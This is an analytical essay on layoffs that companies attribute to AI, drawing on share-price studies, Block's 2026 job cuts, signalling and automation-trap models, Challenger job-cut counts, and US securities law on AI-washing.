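In late 2025, Goldman Sachs found that most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave what its analysts called benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. Clifford (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that these companies' shares fell by an average of 2 percent, even though their explanations should have pleased investors. Shares of companies that specifically cited restructuring fell further.

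Clifford wrote that such layoffs had "long been associated with a pop in the stock". The pop was small, at least before 2000, and the average for layoffs attributed to reorganisation peaked at 0.2 percent in that period. The 2 percent fall that Goldman found is much larger. If Goldman measured it in a similar way, companies that gave a benign explanation for layoffs in 2025 did worse than companies that admitted to weak demand in the 1970s.

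It is hard to know how similar the measurements were, because Clifford doesn't report how many companies Goldman studied, over how many days it measured returns, or which index, if any, it subtracted. The number of companies matters a good deal. If returns varied as much as Farber and Hallock found in the 1990s, an average of −2 percent would be just distinguishable from chance in a sample of 28 announcements. Technology shares in 2025 would probably require a larger sample because their prices vary more.

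Goldman's analysts thought investors didn't believe the companies' reasons for the layoffs. Compared with others in the same industries, the companies announcing layoffs had slower profit growth and faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs. The analysts concluded that some were really cutting jobs to make up for falling profitability and more expensive debt. Investors could already see the debt and past profits in published accounts, so these alone can't have been news. A layoff could still be news if investors took it as a sign that managers expected the next few quarters to be worse.

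The same figures could also reflect investment in AI, because a company that builds data centres or buys a lot of computing power will show higher capital spending and often more debt, whether or not it is in trouble. Mark Ma, who teaches business at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that he and colleagues had examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. They found that announcements of AI-related job cuts became more frequent as announcements of AI investment did, and that some companies cut jobs first to free up money for the investment.

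If that is common, many "AI layoffs" are made to fund AI spending rather than as a result of AI. Investors would then learn from the announcement that the company is about to spend heavily on AI with uncertain returns, and they may sell for that reason even if they believe the company's explanation. Slower profit growth fits Goldman's explanation better, but it also fits this one if the spending has begun to reduce profit.

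Ma's team also measured share returns, in the closest thing so far to an academic event study of AI-attributed layoffs. The average return was close to zero. Ma named Block as one of the companies whose shares jumped, but the reaction to more than half of the announcements was "negative or close to zero".

That last figure is not very informative, because even if returns were spread evenly around zero, more than half would be negative or slightly positive. The average is more informative. It looks similar to the average for all US layoffs in the 1990s and better than Goldman's −2 percent, perhaps because Ma's five years include earlier announcements that investors received more favorably, or because the two samples define an AI layoff differently.

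Ma attributes the weak response to hidden costs. His team analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews overall. Job security was the biggest worry. The wider project covers more than 3,200 companies, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, but managers' optimism about AI was not linked to productivity. In his account, layoffs frighten the remaining employees, who then use AI badly or reluctantly, and the company loses some of the productivity it hoped for.

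Fear of losing their jobs may well make employees less productive, but a company's struggles could also be what makes its employees afraid. The share returns don't require an explanation specific to AI, because the average stock market reaction to layoffs was already about zero a generation earlier.

Investors also had reason to doubt that AI had saved companies much work. Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90 percent of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. In at least one well-known reversal, the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had boasted of replacing people with AI, ended its hiring freeze in 2025 and began adding staff.

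Even real savings may not benefit shareholders for long. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told CNBC that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, none of them ends up ahead, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). Similarly, cheaper rivals could force Block to pass on its savings. Investors would then react weakly even if the company was telling the truth about those savings.

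### Share prices months later

In May 2026, the US business news channel CNBC looked at 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. On 15 May, shares in 13 of them were lower than on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25 percent, according to Market Briefs.

The 25 percent is the average decline among the thirteen that fell and excludes the ten that did not. The average for all 23 would be a loss of about 14 percent if the other ten had gained nothing, and zero if they had gained 32.5 percent on average.

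Thirteen falls out of 23 is no good reason to think that a company's shares were more likely to fall than to rise after it announced AI layoffs. If falls and rises were equally likely, there would be at least thirteen falls out of 23 about a third of the time.

Market Briefs describes all 23 companies as members of the S&P 500, but one of its three examples, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, has never been in that index. Either the sample included companies outside the index or Fiverr was not part of the sample. The three examples also differ widely.

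| Company | Jobs cut | Reason given | Share price change to 15 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | 30% of staff | Becoming an "AI-first" company | −54% |
| Nike | Nearly 800 | Automation in US distribution centres | −35% |
| Salesforce | 4,000 | AI agents replacing some support staff | −32% |

Nike cut roughly 1 percent of its workforce, in warehouses, where companies have been automating for decades. These layoffs are unlikely to explain why the company lost a third of its value in four months. Tariffs are a more likely cause, since Nike makes most of its shoes in Asia, and Market Briefs lists them among the other pressures on these companies.

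Salesforce shows why share price falls after layoffs need to be compared with a benchmark. It announced 4,000 job cuts in September 2025, and its shares had fallen 32 percent by the middle of May. But software shares fell by almost 30 percent between October and February alone, according to BIS figures. Most of Salesforce's decline therefore seems to reflect the fall across its industry, and would probably have happened without the layoffs.

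Subtracting a benchmark could also make the layoffs look worse. Market Briefs noted that the overall market had been reaching record highs. CNBC's tally uses no benchmark, so a company whose shares gained 5 percent while the S&P 500 gained 10 percent counts as a success. More than 13 of the 23 companies may have lagged the S&P 500, though perhaps fewer lagged their own industries.

Even with a good benchmark, such long periods would hide the effect of a layoff. In the 1990s the standard deviation of abnormal returns over three days was 5.3 percent. If daily movements are independent, the spread grows with the square root of time. Eight months contain about 56 periods of three trading days, so the spread becomes

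5.3 × √56 ≈ 40 percent.

The standard error of the average across 23 companies is then about 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point over three days. A three-day event study of the same 23 companies would very likely detect a true effect of 5 percent that a study like CNBC's could miss.

CNBC's comparison also leaves out investors' reaction to layoffs announced in the morning, because it starts from that day's closing price, which already includes the reaction.

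The count is better suited to showing whether shareholders who bought on the news had made money by May, and many hadn't. A company can't expect a layoff to protect its shares from a bad year in its industry, and an investor who treated the words "AI" and "layoffs" as a signal to buy would have done poorly with these three.

TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same count, also cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that layoffs do not improve the return on AI investment. If Gartner is right, the disappointing share prices may partly reflect disappointing savings, but confirming this would require a record of what each company saved.

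### How unusual Block was

About 95.5 percent of the 4,273 layoffs in Farber and Hallock's sample moved the share price by less than 10 percent in either direction over three days. Block's single-day abnormal return was more than three times the standard deviation for the 1990s, which places it among the rarest results.

Some of that is because Block's share price is volatile. It swung by similar amounts in February 2025 and November 2026. The companies in Farber and Hallock's study were older and larger, and half of them had around 49,000 employees or more. A 17 percent move would have been extraordinary for most of them, but Block's shares can move roughly that much on very good or very bad results.

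Block eliminated about 41 percent of its jobs, some 25 times the typical proportion in the older data. In those data, stocks did slightly worse after cuts above the median than after smaller ones, by 0.2 of a percentage point, although the difference could easily be chance. But hardly any company in that sample is likely to have cut two-fifths of its staff while its profits were growing, so the older data offer little evidence about such a case.

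Fiverr cut 30 percent of its staff, the closest share to Block's among the companies CNBC followed, and also presented the change as a move to AI. Its shares had more than halved by May. But Fiverr sells the services of freelance writers, designers and programmers, so AI competes directly with what its customers buy, while Block earns its money from payments and loans.

The most important difference is probably that Block gave investors a higher profit forecast. Most companies that announce layoffs leave investors to guess how much of the savings will reach profit and how much will go to AI spending or interest, or offset falling sales. Goldman's analysts suspected that many companies were using the savings to cover such problems. Investors who believed Block's forecast already had an answer to that suspicion.

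This suggests a fairer comparison than the one between Block and the average layoff. Researchers could take companies that announced layoffs and changed their profit forecasts at the same time, and estimate

cumulative abnormal return = a + b × (percentage change in forecast) + c × AI,

where AI is 1 if the company gave AI as a reason and 0 if it did not. The number c would then show how much investors added or subtracted for the AI explanation, given the same change in expected profit. Block's shares rose 16.8 percent and its earnings forecast 14.4 percent, which leaves only about 2.4 points.

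An effect of that size would be hard to establish. If returns vary as much as they did in the 1990s, a difference of 2.4 points would reach two standard errors with about 40 AI-attributed layoffs and 40 others. If today's technology shares vary twice as much, it would take about 160 of each.

There should be enough announcements to choose from. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, reported that AI-related layoffs in 2026 had affected more than 170,000 employees by early October. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* lists only layoffs that the companies themselves tied to AI, automation or the "AI era", which suits a study of what companies say. It also gives figures from Challenger, a firm that tracks layoffs, showing that employers cited AI for 38,579 US job cuts in May 2026, 40 percent of that month's total.

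The companies also come from different industries, so each needs a different benchmark. *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists Meta (social media), Robinhood (stockbroking), Walmart (retail) and Oracle (databases) at the head of the year's AI-driven cuts.

The harder part would be finding enough companies that published a new forecast with the layoff. Timing may also matter. AI was the most cited reason for US job cuts in every month from March to June, so the explanation was fairly new to investors when Block gave it in February but no longer new by June.

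## The incentive to attribute layoffs to AI

Investors may bid up a company's stock after it announces layoffs because they expect lower costs, which gives executives an incentive to cut jobs. If the stock rises more when the company attributes the same cuts to AI, executives who have already decided on layoffs have an incentive to mention AI, even if it had little to do with the decision.

Axios wrote that the rise in Block's shares gave other chief executives a possible motive to do the same, without distinguishing the reward for cutting jobs from the reward for citing AI. A higher profit forecast accounts for most of the rise, so the rise is better evidence of a reward for cutting jobs than of one for citing AI. Executives who read the news coverage could easily have concluded otherwise. CTech's *AI washing*, for example, took a short-lived 24 percent gain in Block's shares as a sign that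 blaming AI may be an effective strategy.

### How the share price reaches executives

Large US companies usually pay their senior executives mostly in shares. A chief executive who holds $40 million in shares gains $2 million when the price rises 5 percent, whether investors are responding to the savings from layoffs or to the company's explanation that AI is the reason for them.

Executives typically have to wait several years before they can sell the shares they receive. Real savings from job cuts should still be adding to profit by then, but a share price that rose on a false explanation may have fallen back as investors learned more. Long waiting periods therefore weaken the incentive to exaggerate AI's role more than the incentive to cut jobs. Some incentive to exaggerate remains, because companies grant new shares every year and a long-serving executive usually has some to sell.

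Shareholders can also press for cuts directly, by selling their shares or voting against directors. They often compare companies in the same business, and a chief executive whose company compares poorly will face pressure over costs. According to CTech, Malik calculated that Block kept 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit, while PayPal kept 41 cents and the Dutch payments company Adyen kept 53.

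This pressure also affects how executives explain layoffs. Over-hiring is an awkward reason to give shareholders, since the executive announcing the layoffs may have approved the hiring. Attributing the layoffs to AI avoids this problem and suggests that the company has a plan for a technology its shareholders keep asking about. Executives may also care what their peers think. Clifford cited a Fortune colleague's view that having fewer employees was becoming "a badge of honor" among the heads of the largest US companies.

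### Why companies might cut too many jobs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the incentive to cut jobs. In the model, AI really does the work and everyone can foresee the consequences, but companies still cut more jobs than is good for their own owners. The model does not include a stock market or false explanations for layoffs.

In the model, N identical companies sell to the same customers, who include the companies' own workers. Each company chooses α, the fraction of its workers to replace with AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so each replacement saves s = w − c per task. Companies automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into the business rises with each further task at a rate set by k.

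Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the companies' products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits. Each layoff therefore reduces the companies' combined sales by

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w.

The company that lays the worker off keeps the whole saving, but it bears only its own share of the lost sales, ℓ ÷ N. Its most profitable choice is

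α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k.

If all the companies decided together, they would count the whole loss and choose

α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

The difference between these, ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k, is the excess automation. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the companies' products, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their wages. If the wage is $1 per task, s is 70 cents and ℓ is 35 cents. The table shows the result for seven companies with k equal to 1, comparing each company's profit with what it would earn if none of them used AI.

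| | Workers replaced | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| All seven decide together | 35% | +6.1 cents |
| Each decides alone | 65% | +1.6 cents |
| One stays at 35% while six go to 65% | 35% at that company | −2.9 cents at that company |

Companies that decide alone lose almost three-quarters of the profit that AI could have brought them. A company that holds back does even worse, because its rivals' layoffs still reduce its sales and it gives up some of the savings. Each company would go to 65 percent whatever the others did, so they would not keep a promise to hold back.

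Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, 30 cents in this example, would fully correct the problem. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would change how much companies earn but not what they gain from one more layoff. Retraining would partly help by getting people into new jobs. If laid-off workers ended up in better-paid jobs than before, companies would automate too little rather than too much.

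The conclusion depends on nobody else replacing the lost spending. In the basic version, the companies' owners spend none of their profits on the products, and the excess shrinks if they spend some. The model also leaves out central banks, which tend to cut interest rates when spending falls. The paper acknowledges that because the model measures losses in money, it can miss part of the benefit to consumers if AI makes products cheaper.

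Block fits one of the paper's assumptions well, because its 4,200 former employees are a tiny fraction of the people who use Cash App. But the paper takes Dorsey's explanation at face value when it cites Block as a sign that companies are heading into the trap. If Block was mainly correcting its over-hiring, the lost wages would still reduce spending, but other companies could follow only until they had cut their own surplus staff.

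A stock market would probably strengthen the incentive in the model. Investors price in years of savings as soon as they expect them, so an executive paid in shares benefits long before the lost spending reduces any company's sales. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, told Angelo after Block's announcement that once a few companies start cutting jobs, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit".

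### AI as a signal to investors

In that model, everyone knows what AI can do for each company, but real investors don't. Some companies that announce layoffs have AI tools that do the work, while others hired too many people, and the two can look the same from outside.

Economists call this a signalling problem, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. Investors can use a signal to tell good companies from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) applies Spence's reasoning to what companies say about AI. If claiming to be good at AI is equally easy for every company, all of them will make the claim and investors will learn nothing from it, an outcome economists call pooling. The paper adds that generative AI has made such claims even easier, because a company can now produce a sophisticated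 account of technology it barely has.

An example with invented numbers shows what investors would do. Suppose shares rise 15 percent when investors know that AI made the layoffs possible, and fall 2 percent when they know that the company over-hired, because the layoffs confirm that managers made a costly mistake. When a company cites AI and investors can't check, they pay for the average company that does so. If 30 percent of those companies have real AI gains, the return is

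0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × (−2) = +3.1 percent.

If only 10 percent do, it is

0.10 × 15 + 0.90 × (−2) = −0.3 percent.

| Companies citing AI that have real gains | Return after citing AI | Return after admitting over-hiring | Advantage of citing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +15.0% | −2.0% | 17.0 points |
| 30% | +3.1% | −2.0% | 5.1 points |
| 10% | −0.3% | −2.0% | 1.7 points |
| None | −2.0% | −2.0% | 0 |

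If investors see only a 10 percent chance that a company's AI gains are real, its shares fall when it cites AI. An over-hired company still benefits from citing AI, because its shares would fall further if it admitted over-hiring. A chief executive with $40 million in shares would be $680,000 better off by citing AI. This hurts companies with real gains, whose shares rise 3.1 percent or fall 0.3 percent, depending on how much investors believe them, when they should rise 15 percent.

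The incentive depends on the difference in stock returns between layoffs that companies attribute to AI and similar layoffs that they don't, so it can exist even if the average return after AI layoffs is poor. Ma's average of about zero, reported in Fortune, and the 2 percent fall that Goldman Sachs found for automation and similar reasons both estimate returns after companies gave such explanations. Neither shows what the same company's return would have been with a different explanation.

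No published study appears to have measured that gap. Farber and Hallock's figures for the 1990s come closest, although they predate AI layoffs. Shares did 0.61 percentage points better after layoffs attributed to reorganisation than after those attributed to weak demand. But the companies that cited weak demand were in fact selling less, and most of them could not have gained the extra 0.61 points just by giving a different reason in the press release.

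A proper test would compare companies in the same condition that gave different reasons for their layoffs. It might be easier to run an experiment in which professional investors read the same layoff announcement, with AI mentioned in a randomly chosen half of the copies, and say what they would pay for the shares. Investors may answer less carefully than they trade, but any difference between the two groups would be due to the mention of AI.

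### Why a profit forecast is harder to fake

Block also raised its profit forecast, which investors can check because it gives a number and a date. If a company promises 14 percent more profit without the savings to produce it, its shares may rise at first, but within about a year it has to report that it fell short. The shares will probably then lose the gain, and investors will trust its next forecast less. A company with real savings expects neither penalty, and in Spence's theory this difference in expected penalties makes a signal informative.

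Companies can fake forecasts, but doing so takes more effort than mentioning AI. An executive may plan to leave before the results arrive, or a company may reach its target by cutting research it will need later. Companies also choose which costs to leave out, as Block did with its restructuring charge.

A company that hired too many people can also meet a higher forecast honestly. If it can convince investors that its costs will stay down, it has less need to mention AI.

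### The dotcom names of 1998 and 1999

In the late 1990s, companies could link themselves to the internet just as easily by changing their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that companies that switched to internet-related names, for example by adding ".com", had abnormal stock returns of about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement.

The researchers also sorted the companies by how much of their business was on the internet. The gains were similar across the groups, even for companies with little or no internet business. This is close to what pooling predicts, except that investors might have learned what many of these companies did by reading their accounts. Investors didn't correct themselves quickly either, since the researchers found no sign of the gains fading during the study period.

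Executives stopped adding ".com" to company names when it no longer raised share prices. After internet shares crashed in 2000, some companies removed it, and Cooper and colleagues (2005), in *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn*, found abnormal returns of about 64 percent over the sixty days around those announcements. If investors came to dislike AI layoffs, companies would presumably describe them differently just as quickly.

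The comparison has limits. A name change alters almost nothing else about a company, so investors are mostly reacting to the name, whereas layoffs also change a company's costs. Many of the dotcom companies were small and obscure, and they changed their names during one of the largest stock market booms in history. Analysts follow most of the companies that announce AI layoffs much more closely. The average return after those layoffs is also about zero, compared with 74 percent for the dotcom name changes. The dotcom studies show that investors have rewarded an empty label before, but they don't show how large the reward for citing AI might be.

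### How often employers cite AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give, and it has listed AI separately since 2023. Deseret News (2025) reported its figures for the first eleven months of 2025, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported those up to July 2026. The totals for November come from the firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), and the AI count for that month comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The row for August to October is calculated by subtraction.

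| | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose 160 percent from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. AI's share of all cuts rose even faster because the total fell, and more than half of that fall came from the end of mass layoffs in government. If employers had cited AI for as many job cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 8 percent.

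These figures don't show which explanations are true, because Challenger records whatever reason the employer gives. AI tools improved a great deal in 2026, so honest attributions should have increased too. The swings within the year are harder to attribute to technology, because AI's capabilities did not collapse in August and recover in November. The count fell from an average of about 16,000 a month through July to fewer than 3,000 a month from August to October, then jumped in November to more than 16 times October's level.

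A few large announcements probably explain much of the swing. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20 to 30 percent of the employees who make and deliver its products by 2030, and CFi.CN linked this to automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. Procter & Gamble alone may therefore account for over half of the month's AI count, though it plans to eliminate the jobs over four years. CME Group (2026) warns that the Challenger data don't distinguish between cuts planned soon and those planned for later.

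The kinds of companies citing AI in November were also unusual. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI and automation to long-term plans. CFi.CN mentioned the insurer Allstate. A consumer products maker has less reason than a software company to impress investors with its grasp of AI, so it is somewhat less likely to be citing AI only for appearances. But factories were automating long before the current AI tools, and a company can now call almost any automation AI.

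### What executives say in surveys

Executives report much less job loss from AI when researchers survey them. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment. Angelo described a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that AI had yet to have a major impact on their companies.

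An executive gains nothing in the stock market by exaggerating in an anonymous survey, so these answers may be more candid than press releases. But they don't prove that the press releases are false. The 142,393 job cuts equal less than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, so a few large companies could have replaced that many people with AI while nine in ten executives truthfully reported no effect.

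Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that AI was not replacing workers in large numbers. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI has affected employment mainly through hiring, as companies leave vacancies unfilled, and that 22- to 25-year-olds have become 14 percent less likely to find a job. The Challenger count would miss this effect, because companies that stop hiring don't announce it or give a reason. Some of the layoffs it does include may also have had nothing to do with AI.

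An Oxford Economics report from January 2026, which Angelo cited, found that many layoffs that chief executives had linked to AI actually resulted from earlier over-hiring. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman has an interest in not being blamed for unemployment, but because he sells AI, he also has an interest in people believing that it can do these jobs.

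Companies can also sincerely believe that AI can replace workers and be wrong. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites some studies in which about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Although nobody had lied, investors who paid more for those companies' shares because they expected lasting savings lost money.

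### Did other companies copy Block?

In March, the month after Block's announcement, employers cited AI for 15,341 job cuts, a quarter of the total and more than for any other reason, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. CFi.CN lists the social media company Snap and the software maker Atlassian with Block among the technology companies that have announced large AI layoffs this year.

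The timing is suggestive but weak evidence of imitation. The new models that Dorsey said had changed his mind became available to every company at about the same time, so several might have reached similar decisions that spring without following Block. Statements from executives that Block's example had persuaded them would be much stronger evidence. The clearest early praise came from an adviser, the leadership expert Stephen Miles, who called the move "exceptionally executed" in *3 questions every CEO needs to ask* (Brady, 2026). The article urged chief executives to ask whether AI was a catalyst for cuts or a cover.

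Announced layoffs in financial technology, Block's own industry, rose 254 percent to 15,034 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Blumenfeld. If that includes the 4,000 or so at Block, the rest of the industry announced about 11,000, compared with roughly 4,200 for the whole industry a year earlier. Those companies had some of the same problems as Block, including years of fast hiring, and could have cut jobs for the same reasons without copying Block.

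The economy as a whole shows little sign of the wave of layoffs that Dorsey predicted. Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts than in the same months of 2025, and their hiring plans were up 36 percent. Axios wrote that other companies would take notice if Block could grow with a much smaller workforce. Block has since grown with fewer staff for three quarters, which gives executives a better reason to copy the cuts than the stock's one-day reaction did.

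### Reasons to play down AI

Companies may also understate AI's role. Employees who believe AI is taking their colleagues' jobs may leave or refuse to help introduce it, and customers and politicians may be angry. CTech contrasts Block with Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its 2025 layoffs were not driven by finances or AI. Jassy had also said that year that Amazon would probably need fewer people as AI automated tasks. These statements could both be true if the automation was still to come, but Amazon also has reason not to tell its more than one million employees that software is replacing them.

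Research on consumers suggests that hiding the use of AI can backfire. *AI-washing* (2025) found that people judged a company more harshly for falsely denying that it used AI than for truthfully saying it didn't, while false boasts about AI had no such effect. The study concerned companies' use of AI in general, and admitting that AI led to layoffs may itself cause anger, so a company might still prefer to deny it and risk being found out.

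This kind of silence would reduce the reward for citing AI. In the invented example, every company that didn't cite AI had over-hired. Suppose instead that 10 percent of them had real AI gains but didn't mention them. Investors would then expect more of companies that don't cite AI, and the return after their layoffs would rise from −2 percent to −0.3 percent. If 30 percent of the companies citing AI had real gains, the advantage of citing it would shrink from 5.1 to 3.4 percentage points. The advantage would disappear if real gains were equally common in both groups.

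A company may also emphasize AI when it explains layoffs to shareholders, who like lower costs, and avoid mentioning it to employees, who fear for their jobs. Block's notice to staff about the November layoffs did not mention AI, although its letters to shareholders had featured it all year.

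## What discourages false AI explanations

In a shareholder letter on 26 February, Dorsey gave AI as the reason for Block's layoffs. Block filed the letter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that day as an attachment to a Form 8-K, but the form's own item on the layoffs doesn't mention AI. It describes a plan to align the company's structure with its "operating model and strategic priorities". The SEC asks companies to use that item to describe the facts and circumstances that led to the cuts, so this phrase is Block's formal explanation for the layoffs.

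The two descriptions don't conflict, because the operating model in the form could well be built around AI. Dorsey wrote in Block's letter that "intelligence" would be at the core of how the company makes decisions, manages risk and builds products. The form's general wording isn't evidence of what Block's executives believed, but it gives doubters much less to test, since almost any reorganisation fits a company's strategic priorities.

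Further down, the same form lists risks that could make Block's results differ from its expectations, including whether AI tools will benefit employees, customers and the pace of innovation as expected. A warning like this can protect a company if its forecasts turn out wrong.

### Filed and furnished documents

Block "furnished" the letter to the SEC rather than "filing" it, so the letter is not covered by Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under Section 18, an investor who relied on a false statement in a filed document can recover losses without proving that the company meant to deceive. To avoid liability, the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Furnishing the letter also keeps it out of later share prospectuses, where liability is even stricter, unless Block expressly includes it.

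Furnishing the letter instead of filing it made little legal difference to Block. Investors rarely sue under Section 18, because each must show that they knew of the particular statement and acted on it. The general ban on securities fraud still applies to furnished letters, as it does to conference calls and posts on X. Block was also following normal practice, since the SEC's rules treat earnings announcements as furnished by default. Section 18 therefore covers the vague description of the layoffs in the filed part of the form, but not the furnished description that credits AI.

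### What an investor would have to prove

The SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break this rule. A company can therefore lay people off without giving a reason. If it does give one, it can't leave out facts when doing so would make the reason misleading, so the rule can in principle apply to a company that used AI but exaggerated its role in the layoffs.

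A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given everything else investors know. A 40 percent staff cut is clearly material. The reason for the cut may be material too, because it affects whether the savings will last. If investors pay more for a company's shares because it cited AI, that is good evidence that the explanation was material, so the materiality requirement creates the most legal risk for companies when they have the most to gain from exaggerating. If investors ignore the explanation, the company has little legal risk but also gains nothing from it.

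A lawsuit against Block could be argued either way. The higher earnings forecast accounts for all but about $1.33 of the $9.17 rise in its shares, so Block could argue that the reason it gave for the layoffs barely affected the price. An investor could answer that people believed the forecast because they believed in the AI tools. Dorsey's admission on X the next day that Block had over-hired would help the company, since anyone who bought shares after that could have known about it. Courts also disregard vague optimism, and the claim that a smaller team "can do more and do it better" may be too vague to support a lawsuit.

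Proving intent is harder, because the investor must show that the executive knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the complaint has to make intent look at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents. An executive who tried new coding models, was impressed and overestimated how many jobs they could replace could offer that as an innocent explanation.

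Investors would also struggle to win a lawsuit over a false motive alone. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), minority shareholders of a bank said its directors had recommended a merger for reasons they did not really hold. The Supreme Court agreed that a statement of reasons can be false, but held that a hidden motive is not enough and that the statement must also mislead people about its subject. The case was about documents sent to shareholders before a vote, but courts have used its reasoning in fraud cases. After a layoff, an investor would have to show both that executives had another reason for the cuts and that the AI tools could not do what the company said. A company that had useful tools but also too many employees would therefore be very hard to hold liable.

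### Predictions and losses

US law gives predictions extra protection from private lawsuits. A company generally can't be held liable in these suits if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Block's Form 8-K therefore cites the sections of law that provide this protection and lists AI among the risks. Courts expect the warnings to be specific to the company, and Block's are fairly specific.

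The law protects predictions like Dorsey's that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and forecasts like the $3.20 billion in adjusted operating income. The protection doesn't cover claims about the present, such as Dorsey's remark about the effect of AI tools that "we're already seeing it internally". When WIRED later asked him about AI-washing, he talked about the future that the tools were presenting. An explanation based on expected gains is safer in court than one based on gains already made, though it gives investors less information.

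An investor also has to show a loss, normally from a fall in the share price when the truth came out. Someone who bought Block at $63.70 in February and still held the shares in early November, at about $84, had gained about 32 percent. If AI had little to do with the layoffs but the business did well anyway, the false explanation might never cause shareholders a loss they could sue over.

The SEC has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and the special protection for predictions doesn't apply to its cases. It still has to prove that the statement was misleading and material.

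### AI-washing cases about products

The SEC's best-known AI-washing cases concern claims about what a product did. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had told clients it used their data in AI models to choose investments, and the SEC found it had not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants, had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system. The company had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people were still helping with most of them.

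In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors. They alleged that he had said AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

Investigators can use records to check a claim that AI takes drive-through orders without human help. They can count the orders that needed a person, and a large number contradicts the claim. To disprove a claim that AI was the reason for a layoff, they would have to work out how many people the company would have employed without AI. No system records that number, and two honest managers at the same company might disagree about it by thousands of jobs.

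A specific explanation for layoffs is much riskier for a company than a vague one, such as that AI "changed how we work", because it is easier to check and closer to a product claim. An investigator could use Block's own records to check Ahuja's statement that code per engineer had risen by more than 40 percent. If Block tells customers of Builderlab, its AI tools service, that the tools let it run with 6,000 people, it is advertising the tools as well as explaining its layoffs. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, has brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI products.

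### Asking employers directly

Lawmakers have tried simply asking employers whether AI caused their layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws usually require US employers to warn workers and the government before a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York began asking on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

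More than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026, and none had ticked the box for automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. This is hard to reconcile with what employers tell the public. If there were an independent 2 percent chance that automation had contributed at each of 160 companies, and all of them answered accurately, the chance of no ticks would be about 4 percent.

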